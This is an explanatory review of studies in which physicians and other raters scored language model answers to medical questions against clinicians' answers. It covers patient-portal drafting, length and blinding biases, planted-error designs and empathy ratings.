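# Physician ratings of language model medical answers and the clinical errors they miss

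## How language models came to answer patients and draft clinicians' text

A language model is a computer system that has learned from large amounts of text to write answers to what people type. A chatbot is a language model built for conversation. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly asked doctors and nurses to score language models' answers to medical questions, often next to answers written by doctors. In many of these studies, the clinicians rated the model's answers higher for quality or empathy. Other researchers have studied clinicians checking messages and notes drafted by a language model, and have found harmful errors that the clinicians did not correct. These findings are hard to reconcile, because both come from trained clinicians reading much the same sort of text. They also matter for how language models are built, because companies use people's ratings, including physicians',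 to decide what a good answer looks like.

### The patient portal and its inbox

Much of the interest in AI-written medical text grew out of the patient portal, a secure website or app where patients see test results and visit summaries, request appointments and repeat prescriptions, and write to their clinicians. American hospitals and practices widely adopted portals after the federal Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act of 2009 promoted electronic health records. By 2017, more than 90% of US health care organizations offered one, according to *Characterizing Patient-Clinician Communication in Secure Medical Messages*. Messaging has since become the portal's most used function, as Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 366 studies.

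Message volume jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic and kept climbing. Jane Long and colleagues published the largest count in the medical journal JAMA in June 2026, using records from more than 2,000 hospitals and 47,000 clinics that use software from Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports their finding that the average patient wrote 0.99 messages a year in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%. Office visits also rose, from 2.37 to 2.77 a year, and telephone calls fell by only 6%, so the messages added to the existing work. Only about 30% of patients sent any message in the first quarter of 2025, and the average among those who did write rose from 2.2 messages a year to 5.4.

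A similar-looking figure, a 157% increase, appears often in papers on AI drafting, including *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). That figure compares the pandemic with the period before it, so it describes an earlier jump. Not every clinic saw growth this large. *Trends in Electronic Health Record Inbox Messaging During the COVID-19 Pandemic* records only a small but lasting increase across one New England network in the first 15 months.

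Clinicians receive all this in an inbox that also holds test results, refill requests and notes from colleagues. Primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, and continue after the clinic closes. Another federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act, adds to the load by requiring the instant release of test results, which patients may read before a doctor has explained them. In a 2022 commentary, *The Electronic Health Record Inbox*, the physicians Sinsky, Shanafelt and Ripp called the inbox an involuntary second job that contributes to burnout. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurers, introduced billing codes for messages, but much of the work goes unpaid because a message qualifies only if it involves a medical decision and takes more than five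 minutes of a clinician's time within a week.

Much of the work of answering patients' messages is typing polite, explanatory prose, which language models do quickly. In 2023, several large American health systems began connecting OpenAI's GPT-4 to their inboxes so that clinicians would find a draft reply when they opened a message. Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of such drafts published between 2023 and 2025. Most tested GPT-4 or older models, so their results describe models that developers have since replaced several times.

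### Three settings

The evidence comes from three kinds of use, and they differ in what stands between the model's text and the patient.

In the simplest case, a chatbot answers the patient directly and no clinician sees the answer. Patients usually use a general product such as ChatGPT, though some health systems now put a chatbot inside their patient portal. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of one. In the summer of 2025, 131 adults at UC San Diego Health used an assistant built on a GPT-4 model to ask about their own test results in a test copy of the portal. The assistant averaged 81 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and 77% of participants said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. But apart from some early checks by the research team, nobody logged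 the assistant's answers or reviewed them systematically for mistakes. One patient, whose report listed several polyps in the colon, asked how much to worry. The researchers comment that the benign tissue was reassuring, that the size of the polyp still called for surveillance, and that patients may need coaching in what to ask. The trial's satisfaction scores do not measure whether a patient learned that surveillance was needed.

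When a model drafts a reply, a clinician stands between the model and the patient. The software passes the patient's message to the model, often with parts of the medical record such as the plan from the last visit, and displays the draft beneath the message. The clinician can start from the draft or write a new reply, and either version goes out in the clinician's name. The clinician can check the draft for errors against the chart, which is a click or two away. Whether busy clinicians do so when a draft reads well is an empirical question.

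An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts a clinical note, which the clinician checks and signs. *Large Language Models in Surgery* lists Abridge, Nuance DAX Copilot and DeepScribe among the main products and calls scribes perhaps the most widely adopted use of language models in electronic records. It also cites a multicenter study by Olson and colleagues in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days of starting to use a scribe. This drop helps explain why scribes were adopted quickly, even as other researchers were still counting the errors in the notes.

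Checking a note differs from checking a reply because the clinician has to compare the note with their own memory of the consultation, which fades over the day. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, since nothing on the page shows that the software left out a symptom the patient mentioned. The next doctor to open the record will have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### How widely clinicians and patients use these tools

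The best figures for American hospitals come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analyzed a national survey of 2,203 hospitals carried out between April and October 2025. It estimates that 73% of hospitals had AI scribes, 42% used AI to write portal messages and 32% had a chatbot for patients. About 77% used generative AI (software that produces new text or images) in some form. The share using generative AI tools integrated with the record system rose from 31.5% in 2024, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, to 61% in 2025.

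A hospital may have a tool that few of its clinicians use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 19% said they used AI to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9% in 2024. Another 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category too broad to show how many used AI scribes. Use has probably grown since. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of US physicians said they used AI daily, many of them for clinical questions as well as paperwork. Doximity, which published the survey, runs an online network for physicians and sells AI tools to them, so the figure deserves some caution.

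Patients who go straight to a chatbot far outnumber all of these. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January. American users can now connect their medical records to it. Comparable figures for hospitals and physicians outside the United States are harder to find, and nearly everything known about drafted replies comes from American clinics using one vendor's software.

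### Rating studies and planted-error studies

Most of the favorable evidence on language models comes from rating studies. Researchers collect patients' questions, obtain an answer to each from a clinician and another from a model, and ask raters to score both. The scale usually has five points, from something like "very poor" to "very good". The researchers average the scores over raters and questions and compare the two means. In the best-known example, from 2023, John Ayers and colleagues took questions and physicians' answers from Reddit and had ChatGPT answer the same questions.

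Researchers keep the comparison fair by not telling raters who or what wrote each answer (blinding) and by randomizing the order of the answers. Blinding matters because the label alone can shift opinion. In a study by Cavalier and colleagues, included in Hu and colleagues' review, people were slightly less satisfied with a reply once they learned that AI had taken part in it. Random order ensures that any habit of favoring the first answer, or of tiring by the last, affects the model's and clinicians' answers equally. Blinding is imperfect because raters may still recognize the kind of author from the style. In another of the reviewed studies, by Baxter and colleagues, the model's replies were about three times as long as the clinicians', and Nov and colleagues found that laypeople could tell the two kinds of author apart about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

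The studies are often small as well. Liu and colleagues had four primary care physicians judge replies to ten messages, and Kim and colleagues had six clinicians judge replies to 59.

Averaging can also hide dangerous answers. Suppose that a model writes a hundred answers, of which 95 score 4.5 and the other five are dangerous and score 1. The model's mean is 4.3, which is higher than that of a group of doctors whose hundred answers all score 4, although none of the doctors' answers would have hurt anybody. This assumes that the raters caught all five dangerous answers. If they missed any and scored them higher, the model's lead would be larger.

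In a planted-error study, researchers write or choose a set of drafts and put a known error, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning sign, into some of them. They ask clinicians to handle the drafts as they would in ordinary work, then count how many of the flawed ones the clinicians corrected or flagged. They can calculate a detection rate because they know how many errors there are, which they would not know in a rating study. If the other drafts are sound, the researchers can also distinguish clinicians who read carefully from those who rewrite everything.

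Researchers cannot responsibly plant errors in real patients' messages, so this work needs a simulated inbox. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal* describes an isolated platform for testing AI message tools in general, and argues that connecting them to live records too early puts data integrity at risk. Simulation is less realistic than practice, however. Participants may be more careful than usual because they know they are in a study, or less careful because they know no patient is waiting. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes unprompted. A detection rate therefore applies to the particular errors and task studied, not to the profession in general.

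### Approval, error and detection

Three questions about a medical answer are easily confused: whether clinicians approve of it, whether it contains an error, and whether anyone notices the error. Any of these can vary while the others stay the same. A physician may give an accurate answer a low score for its cold tone, give a high score despite noticing a small mistake, or give a high score because they missed the mistake. A rating study measures approval. It measures error only if someone checks the answers against an independent standard, and even then it does not show which errors the raters noticed. In a planted-error study, researchers insert the errors in advance and measure whether people notice them.

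The difference affects how to read even the strongest recent results. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison in which physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models, 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then free to all users, above the physicians' on every criterion and found fewer failures in them, such as missed red flags. This is good evidence that physicians approve of the model's answers, but weaker evidence that the answers contain fewer errors, because the panel could count only the failures it spotted. A lower count could mean that failures were rarer or that they were harder to see. OpenAI's automated monitoring of real health conversations, which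 does not depend on the panel, showed a 71% drop in two months in the rate of responses with a flagged factual problem. This supports the reading that errors did become rarer, at least the kinds an automated monitor can flag.

Developers also use ratings to train models, adjusting them to produce more of what people score highly. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving higher scores to answers people are more likely to prefer. They adjust the language model over many rounds until its answers score higher. An error counts against an answer only if a rater noticed it, or if the reward model learned to penalize it from similar errors that raters noticed elsewhere. By June 2026, physicians had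 reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers for OpenAI. The company says it turns their feedback into rubrics, which list what a good answer must and must not do, and other criteria for evaluating models. This is less direct than training on raw preferences. A rubric can name a mistake that a hurried reader would miss, but only if the physician who wrote it thought of that mistake.

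## Rated quality: when clinicians preferred the chatbot's answer

A quality rating is a clinician's score for how good an answer is overall. Raters largely decide for themselves what "good" means, so a low score may reflect a wrong dose or a curt tone. Nobody can tell from a low average how much was due to errors and how much to tone.

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, defined quality of information more narrowly, using eight considerations that included strength of evidence, completeness, brevity and fit to the particular patient. Raters had to combine all eight into one score, so a thorough answer with a mistake could score as well as a correct answer that left something out.

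Even a score labeled "accuracy" can measure more than factual correctness. Liu and colleagues, in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, asked physicians to judge in a single item whether an answer was clinically accurate and whether it soundly answered the patient's question. One patient with Covid wanted to know what else to do, and the real reply only asked when the symptoms had started, because the date would determine whether the patient could have an antiviral drug. Nothing in that reply is false, and it may well be the right thing to ask first, but it doesn't yet answer the question. The physicians' median accuracy score was neutral for the real replies and positive for ChatGPT's. It is impossible to tell how much of that gap reflects factual mistakes.

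### The Reddit study

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known rating study and one of the earliest. ChatGPT did not then meet American privacy rules for health records, so the researchers took patients' questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members where anybody can post a medical question. Volunteers answer, and moderators check the credentials of those who say they are health professionals. The researchers drew 195 questions at random from October 2022, each with a physician's answer. In late December, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted each question into a fresh session and saved the reply. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind current models.

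Three members of a small team of licensed health professionals judged each pair of answers, for a total of 585 evaluations. They saw the two answers in random order, without giveaway phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". They chose the better answer, then scored both answers on information quality and "empathy or bedside manner".

The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the evaluations. Its mean quality score was 4.13, a little better than "good", and the physicians' was 3.26, a little better than "acceptable". Averaged over the three raters, 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers were "good" or "very good", compared with 22.1% of the physicians', and 2.6% of ChatGPT's answers were below "acceptable", compared with 27.2% of the physicians'. The gap was wider for empathy, where ChatGPT averaged 3.65 and the physicians 2.15. Of ChatGPT's answers, 45.1% were rated empathetic or very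 empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

Some of the published examples suggest what the raters valued. In one, a person had hit their head on a metal bar while running. The physician listed danger signs, such as vomiting, confusion and a worsening headache, and told the person to rush to an emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. ChatGPT gave a similar list in a longer, gentler answer. The raters scored the physician's answer higher for quality, 4.67 against 4.33, but all three preferred ChatGPT's, perhaps because its empathy score was twice as high.

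Another person had swallowed a toothpick. ChatGPT wrote that toothpicks can puncture the digestive tract, but also that someone without symptoms could safely assume the toothpick had passed through. That doesn't follow, because a toothpick may still be in the gut before it causes any pain. Both ChatGPT and the physician told the person to get help if pain developed. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, and they gave it 4.67 for quality, against 3.33 for the physician's. We can't tell from the scores whether they missed the false reassurance or noticed it and forgave it.

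Ayers and colleagues also calculated the correlation between quality and empathy scores, which was 0.59 for the physicians' answers and 0.32 for ChatGPT's. Squaring these figures shows that the two scores shared about 35% of their variation for the physicians and 10% for ChatGPT. The gap may come from how much the answers themselves varied. Some physicians typed one line and others wrote a paragraph, which gave both more information and more comfort, so the two scores rose together. ChatGPT's answers were almost always long and polite, and their quality scores bunched near the top of the scale, which tends to weaken a correlation. This explanation is at least as likely as the raters having separated information from warmth better when they read the chatbot's answers.

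The researchers acknowledged their study's weaknesses. The raters were co-authors of the paper, and nobody had validated the two scales beforehand. Most importantly, the raters assessed accuracy and invented information only as part of their overall judgment of quality. The study therefore established that a few clinicians liked ChatGPT's answers much better than a Reddit volunteer's, but it did not count the errors in either.

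### How much of the preference was length

ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. A longer answer has room for more facts and kind words, but it also gives an impression of care, so raters may reward length itself. Ayers and colleagues checked this by looking only at the longer physician replies. Raters preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of evaluations against physician replies above the median length, and in 62.0% against the longest quarter.

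The chatbot's lead shrank but did not disappear. However, this test only partly controls for length. The longest quarter of the physicians' replies began at 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168, so many comparisons in this subset must still have set a long answer against a much shorter one. We can't tell from these figures what the raters would have preferred at equal length.

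It is not clear that researchers should remove the effect of length from ratings. A physician needs more words to tell a patient which symptoms to watch for than to write that it will probably be fine, and a rater who prefers the longer reply for that reason is judging its substance. Length distorts ratings only when the extra words add nothing a patient could use or make a rater less likely to notice something wrong.

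Raters don't always prefer longer answers, either. Krichevsky and colleagues copied much of the Reddit study's method at the drug information center of Hannover Medical School in Germany, where hospital doctors send difficult questions about medicines. They put 70 consecutive questions to ChatGPT, again running on GPT-3.5, and compared its answers with the ones the center had sent. The answers were close in length to those in the Reddit study, with a median of 186 words for ChatGPT and 77 for the center's physicians. This time the three raters preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases, and the median quality score was 5 for the physicians and 2 for ChatGPT.

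This study differed from the Reddit study in several ways. The questions came from professionals, and nearly all concerned a particular patient. The researchers typed them in German, a language in which GPT-3.5 had much less training than in English. The human answers were also far better than a volunteer's quick reply, because a team had drafted each one and a senior physician had approved it, typically after 30 to 120 minutes of work. ChatGPT also made serious mistakes. It described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. Raters who knew the subject could hardly miss these errors, and fluent prose did not make up for them.

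### Replies from the patient's own clinic

A better test of the Reddit result uses real portal messages and the replies that patients' own clinicians sent. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) used messages from primary care clinics at NYU Langone Health in New York, where GPT-4 was already drafting replies that clinicians could not yet see. Sixteen primary care physicians gave 344 ratings of the drafts and real replies without knowing who or what had written each one.

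The large gap in quality disappeared. The drafts averaged 3.53 for information content (accuracy, completeness and relevance combined) and the clinicians' replies averaged 3.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drafts scored higher on communication style, 3.70 against 3.38. The physicians considered 69% of the drafts and 65% of the real replies more useful than starting from a blank page. When answers were weak, they most often faulted the clinicians' replies for being incomplete, while they faulted the drafts more often for irrelevance. Some commented that a draft had missed how urgent the message was.

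The study's selection of messages limits what it can show about correctness. Before the survey, the researchers excluded every message that a rater could not judge without further context, such as a laboratory value or the name of a medicine. This removed 199 of the 576 messages they reviewed, about a third. The exclusion was sensible because raters couldn't have scored those replies fairly, but those are also the messages where a draft can read well and still contradict the patient's record.

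The physicians also hardly agreed with one another. Small and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or from chance. It was 0.11 for information content, 0.09 for communication style and 0.01 for usability, so differences between the replies accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the information scores. Averages over many ratings can still show which group of replies physicians prefer, but one physician's rating of a single reply was almost no help in predicting another physician's rating of it.

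In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025) limited length by asking GPT-3.5 for replies of preferably under 150 characters. They surveyed 49 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania, about two thirds of them nurse practitioners and other advanced practice providers. The clinicians scored GPT-3.5's replies higher for readability and for empathy (3.57 against 3.07). The scores for medical accuracy, 4.05 and 3.95, did not differ significantly. The model thus kept its advantage in empathy when it wrote briefly, although the researchers had also told it to be compassionate.

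The lack of a difference in accuracy is only limited evidence that GPT-3.5 was as accurate as the doctors. Each participant saw ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors, but the replies answered different patient messages, so the model's questions may have been easier or harder. Kaur and colleagues also note that they did not design the study to show equal accuracy, which would have required a larger sample and a preset limit on how much worse the model could be.

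In dermatology, reviewers preferred the physicians' answers. Reynolds and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the quality of ChatGPT- and physician-generated responses to patients' dermatology questions*, took 31 portal messages and the replies from the patients' own dermatologists, and had GPT-3.5 answer the same messages. Ten blinded reviewers, seven of them physicians, strongly preferred the dermatologists' replies and scored them higher for readability and even for empathy. The review by Hu and colleagues also lists significant advantages for the dermatologists in accuracy and overall quality. The same model had been rated well above the Reddit volunteers. The most likely reason for the reversal seems to be that a dermatologist who has seen the patient's skin can say something specific about it, while GPT-3.5 had only the message. However, 31 messages from one specialty are too few to confirm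 this.

Smaller studies in the same review mostly fit the pattern at NYU and Pennsylvania. In a study by Robinson and colleagues, two urologists rated chatbots about as accurate as a urologist, and more complete and empathetic. Soroudi and colleagues used questions from patients having breast reconstruction and found higher empathy scores for chatbots but no significant difference in accuracy. When clinicians rated models from 2023 and 2024 higher, it was usually for manner and sometimes for completeness. The models' advantage tended to shrink or disappear when researchers asked about accuracy separately. Liu and colleagues' study of ten messages is an exception, but it used the double-barreled question described above.

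### Raters who can guess the author

In Hannover, the three raters recognized between 98.6% and 100% of ChatGPT's answers as machine-written, so the blinding failed. The raters had also written the paper, and a dislike of AI advice could have lowered their scores. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a Danish study of a similar service that had nearly the opposite result. Helgestad and colleagues put clinicians' questions about medicines to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and evaluators judged the answers as good as or better than the physicians' in 80% and 98% of cases, respectively. Those evaluators also knew which answers were ChatGPT's, and they were not independent.

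The clinicians in Pennsylvania did less well at guessing who wrote each reply. They recognized 73% of GPT-3.5's replies but also mistook half of the doctors' replies for a machine's, and overall they were right about 60% of the time. The good guessers' ratings did not differ significantly from the others', which is some reassurance that recognition didn't drive the result.

Ayers and colleagues did not report whether their raters could tell the answers apart. The raters, who preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6% of the time, probably knew much of the time which answer they were choosing, because one was typically four times as long as the other and the raters had helped to run the study. This doesn't show that they favored ChatGPT deliberately.

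### Comparisons with current models

Newer models have done better against stronger human competition. In the comparison that OpenAI published in June 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant came out ahead of physicians. The comparison fixed two faults of the Reddit study by giving the physicians unlimited time and internet access and by having the panel score accuracy separately from communication and completeness. The panel also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to ask for context it needed or to adapt its advice to local health care. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and in its post it did not report the lengths of the answers or any measure of agreement within the panel.

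OpenAI has also compared its models with physicians on HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations with about 48,000 scoring criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks whether each answer meets the criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors' judgments about as well as doctors agreed with one another. Answers by o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than answers by physicians.

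HealthBench Professional, a harder successor released in 2026, covers consultations, medical writing and research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physician-written answers scored 43.7, again with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version with built-in medical search. Among other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.20 36.1. About a third of the test came from doctors who had been trying to make models fail, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest conversations, which if anything should have favored the physicians.

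These scores differ from quality ratings because the grader checks each answer against a list instead of giving an overall impression. A charming answer scores poorly unless it contains the listed items, which makes the physicians' lower scores harder to explain by tone. Length can still matter, because a physician's short, correct answer gets credit only for the points it covers, and a model that writes four paragraphs has more chances to hit each item.

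A model used as a grader also has its own bias. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three leading models and human specialists judged the same pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 favored its own answers so strongly that its ranking of the systems correlated negatively with the specialists'. However, those models judged without a list of criteria, so the problem is probably smaller in HealthBench, which provides one.

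In a 2025 *Nature* study of Google's research chatbot AMIE, Tao Tu and colleagues had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and consult either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate, and this result depends much less on the specialists' preferences because the correct diagnoses were set beforehand. The primary care physicians were at some disadvantage, since most doctors don't diagnose new patients by text chat.

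These results suggest that tone is not the only reason clinicians prefer current models' answers. The models now outscore physicians who have time to think, both on criteria written in advance and on cases with known diagnoses. No large published study has yet repeated, with current models, the dermatology comparison that GPT-3.5 lost, in which the human author knew the patient and had the chart.

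### What clinicians reward when they compare two models

As models have overtaken the human baseline, many researchers have dropped it. They instead ask clinicians to choose between two models' answers, so differences in time and fatigue between humans and models no longer affect the comparison. If clinicians chose mostly for correctness, their choices in these studies should depend little on length and presentation.

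Feng and colleagues had 149 practicing physicians compare blinded answers from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool built on language models, with answers from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Physicians had typed the 620 questions into OpenEvidence, and each rater saw questions from their own specialty. OpenEvidence won on all five dimensions. On accuracy, its win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate. OpenEvidence had supplied the questions and emailed the survey, and about half of the raters had accounts with it. However, it also led on accuracy among raters without accounts.

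GPT-5.5 also wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. When Feng and colleagues separated the comparisons by length, every system, including GPT-5.5, won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. Ratings of accuracy and completeness varied most with length. This is natural for completeness but worrying for accuracy, since adding true sentences to a correct answer doesn't make it more correct. The physicians may have counted a missing caveat as an inaccuracy, which is defensible, or taken thoroughness as a sign that the writer knew the subject.

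The physicians also worked quickly, completing half of the ratings in 127 seconds or less. In that time they had to read two answers and score them on five dimensions. This was long enough to notice a claim that contradicted what they already knew, but not to look much up. Physicians who rated the same pair agreed only modestly. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the dimensions and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. Feng and colleagues call the higher figures moderate to high, but the usual conventions rate them lower.

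On the MedArena website, clinicians ask their own questions and choose between answers from two anonymous models. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 of these preferences, 153 of them with a written reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. After the researchers adjusted for formatting and for which model wrote each answer, length no longer predicted the choice, but lists and bold text did. Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians want substantive detail rather than length. Accuracy may also come up less often on such a site because people tend to ask questions they can't answer themselves, which makes it hard for them to tell which of two confident answers is right.

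In *Preferred, Not Safer*, the largest of these studies and the most critical of preferences, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26,804 blinded choices between models from more than 736 clinicians in 28 countries. For 5,168 of these choices, they had the same clinician's scores for both answers on safety criteria and the other data they needed. The clinician had rated the preferred answer no higher than the rejected one for harmlessness in 46.0% of these 5,168 choices, and no higher for accuracy in 39.0%. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

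Elhassan and colleagues' own figures support a milder conclusion, because nearly all of those cases were ties. Clinicians chose an answer they had rated as more harmful in only 4.0% of comparisons, and one they had rated as less accurate in 2.1%. If two answers seem equally safe, it is reasonable to pick the clearer one. Scores for accuracy and harmlessness also predicted the choices almost as well as a group of "surface" features did (0.55 versus 0.59 on a measure of fit). But the surface group included completeness, which is not superficial in medicine, because a missing warning can do as much damage as a false statement.

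Clinicians rarely prefer an answer they believe is medically worse. The more serious problem is that the same person gave both the preference and the safety score after reading the same text. If a clinician overlooked a wrong dose, both ratings would be too favorable, and they would still agree.

### When a high rating is evidence of correctness

A high rating is evidence that an answer is correct to the extent that raters give high ratings to correct answers more often than to wrong ones. Suppose that 90 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and that raters give high ratings to 72 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Then 72 of the 78 highly rated answers are correct, or 92%. Because 90% of all the answers are correct, a high rating adds very little information. If raters had given a high rating to only one wrong answer, 72 of the 73 highly rated answers would be correct, or nearly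 99%.

The raters are equally pleased with the correct answers in both cases, and the model's average score would differ only slightly. The difference is in how they treat the wrong answers, which depends partly on their knowledge. In Hannover, Krichevsky and colleagues asked raters directly about factual errors. The specialist with 23 years of experience found them in 39 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, while a resident with four years of experience found them in 23. Both preferred the physicians' answers almost every time. The three raters agreed closely on which answer was better (0.94 on a scale similar to kappa) but much less on whether an answer contained an error (0.49).

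Raters also need something to check the answer against. For a portal message this is usually the patient's chart, which the raters in most of these studies did not have. For a general medical question it may be a guideline or a paper. One part of OpenAI's testing of ChatGPT for Clinicians included such a reference. Three doctors independently specified the correct sources for 355 questions, and the tool cited those sources more often than human doctors did. OpenAI also reports that doctors rated 99.6% of the tool's responses in 6,924 test conversations as safe and accurate, which is far better than any 2023 model could have achieved. The doctors objected to fewer than 30 responses, though that count excludes any errors they missed.

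## Rated empathy and how it differs from rated quality

An empathy rating measures how caring or understanding an answer sounds to a reader, not the state of mind of whoever wrote it. Raters can judge this from the text alone, without a chart or guideline.

Health care researchers mostly define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which a language model could plausibly do. Some critics object that a model cannot be empathetic because it cannot feel, but *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), the protocol for a review of the subject, argues that this standard is stricter than the one medicine usually applies. An empathy rating measures the communication, and it reflects the understanding only as far as a single reply shows it.

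A high empathy rating doesn't establish that a patient felt cared for, was satisfied or received correct advice. Whether people feel cared for depends partly on who they think is writing to them. Satisfaction also depends on whether the reply solved the problem. A patient who asks for a refill and gets a kind reply but no prescription may find the reply empathetic and still be annoyed.

Wording strongly affects empathy ratings. In an Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), people rated two health summaries very differently for empathy, mainly because of tone, narrative voice and word choice, and much less because of clinical content. Readers also differ in what they find warm. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* (Robinson, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), two urologists scored the same 120 answers to questions about an enlarged prostate. Their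 agreement (kappa) was 0.34 for completeness but 0.04 for empathetic tone, which is barely better than chance.

### The pooled evidence

Chatbots usually score higher than clinicians for empathy. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the two on questions from real patients. Chatbots scored significantly higher in 13 of them, and dermatologists scored higher in the other two. Thirteen of the 15 studies, all of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, reported enough data to combine. These studies used different scales, so the researchers divided each difference in means by the spread of the scores. The pooled standardized mean difference was 0.87 in the chatbots' favor (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). At that difference, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would seem more empathetic than a randomly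 chosen clinician reply about 73% of the time.

The studies behind that average had very different results, and chance does not explain 97% of the variation between them. The difference was 1.91 in the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues and 2.08 in a study of replies to patients' complaints. Only two of the 15 studies used replies that clinicians had written to their own patients with access to their records. The difference was 0.48 in the NYU study and minus 0.99 in the other, where the dermatologists' replies were rated more empathetic. Two studies are too few to be sure, but chatbots may usually score higher partly because they were compared with anonymous strangers.

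The measures were also crude. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, typically one question with five possible answers. The exception, by Maida and colleagues, used the CARE measure, a ten-item questionnaire about empathy in consultations. People with multiple sclerosis rated ChatGPT's answers 1.38 points higher than neurologists' on its scale from 10 to 50, a standardized difference of only 0.15. A second meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), reports a larger pooled difference of 1.02, but it combined only four studies, most of which Howcroft and colleagues had already included.

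All the empathy scores in Howcroft and colleagues' review came from written text, so they leave out the voice, face and posture through which clinicians show much of their concern. The raters were also observers who had not asked the questions themselves. The result can reverse when patients judge text about their own visit. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* reports a trial at an emergency eye service in which patients compared a clinician's discharge explanation with one by GPT-5, without knowing which was which. They rated the clinician's as more empathetic by 0.33 points out of five. They trusted the two about equally, and those with a preference split roughly evenly.

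### Who the reader thinks wrote the reply

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used 65 of the Reddit questions to test whether empathy ratings depend on who readers think wrote the reply. They recruited 1,454 American adults online and asked each to imagine being the patient and rate one reply. They labeled the replies' authorship at random, so some people read ChatGPT's replies believing a physician had written them, and others read physicians' replies believing ChatGPT had.

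| Actual author | Author named to readers | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

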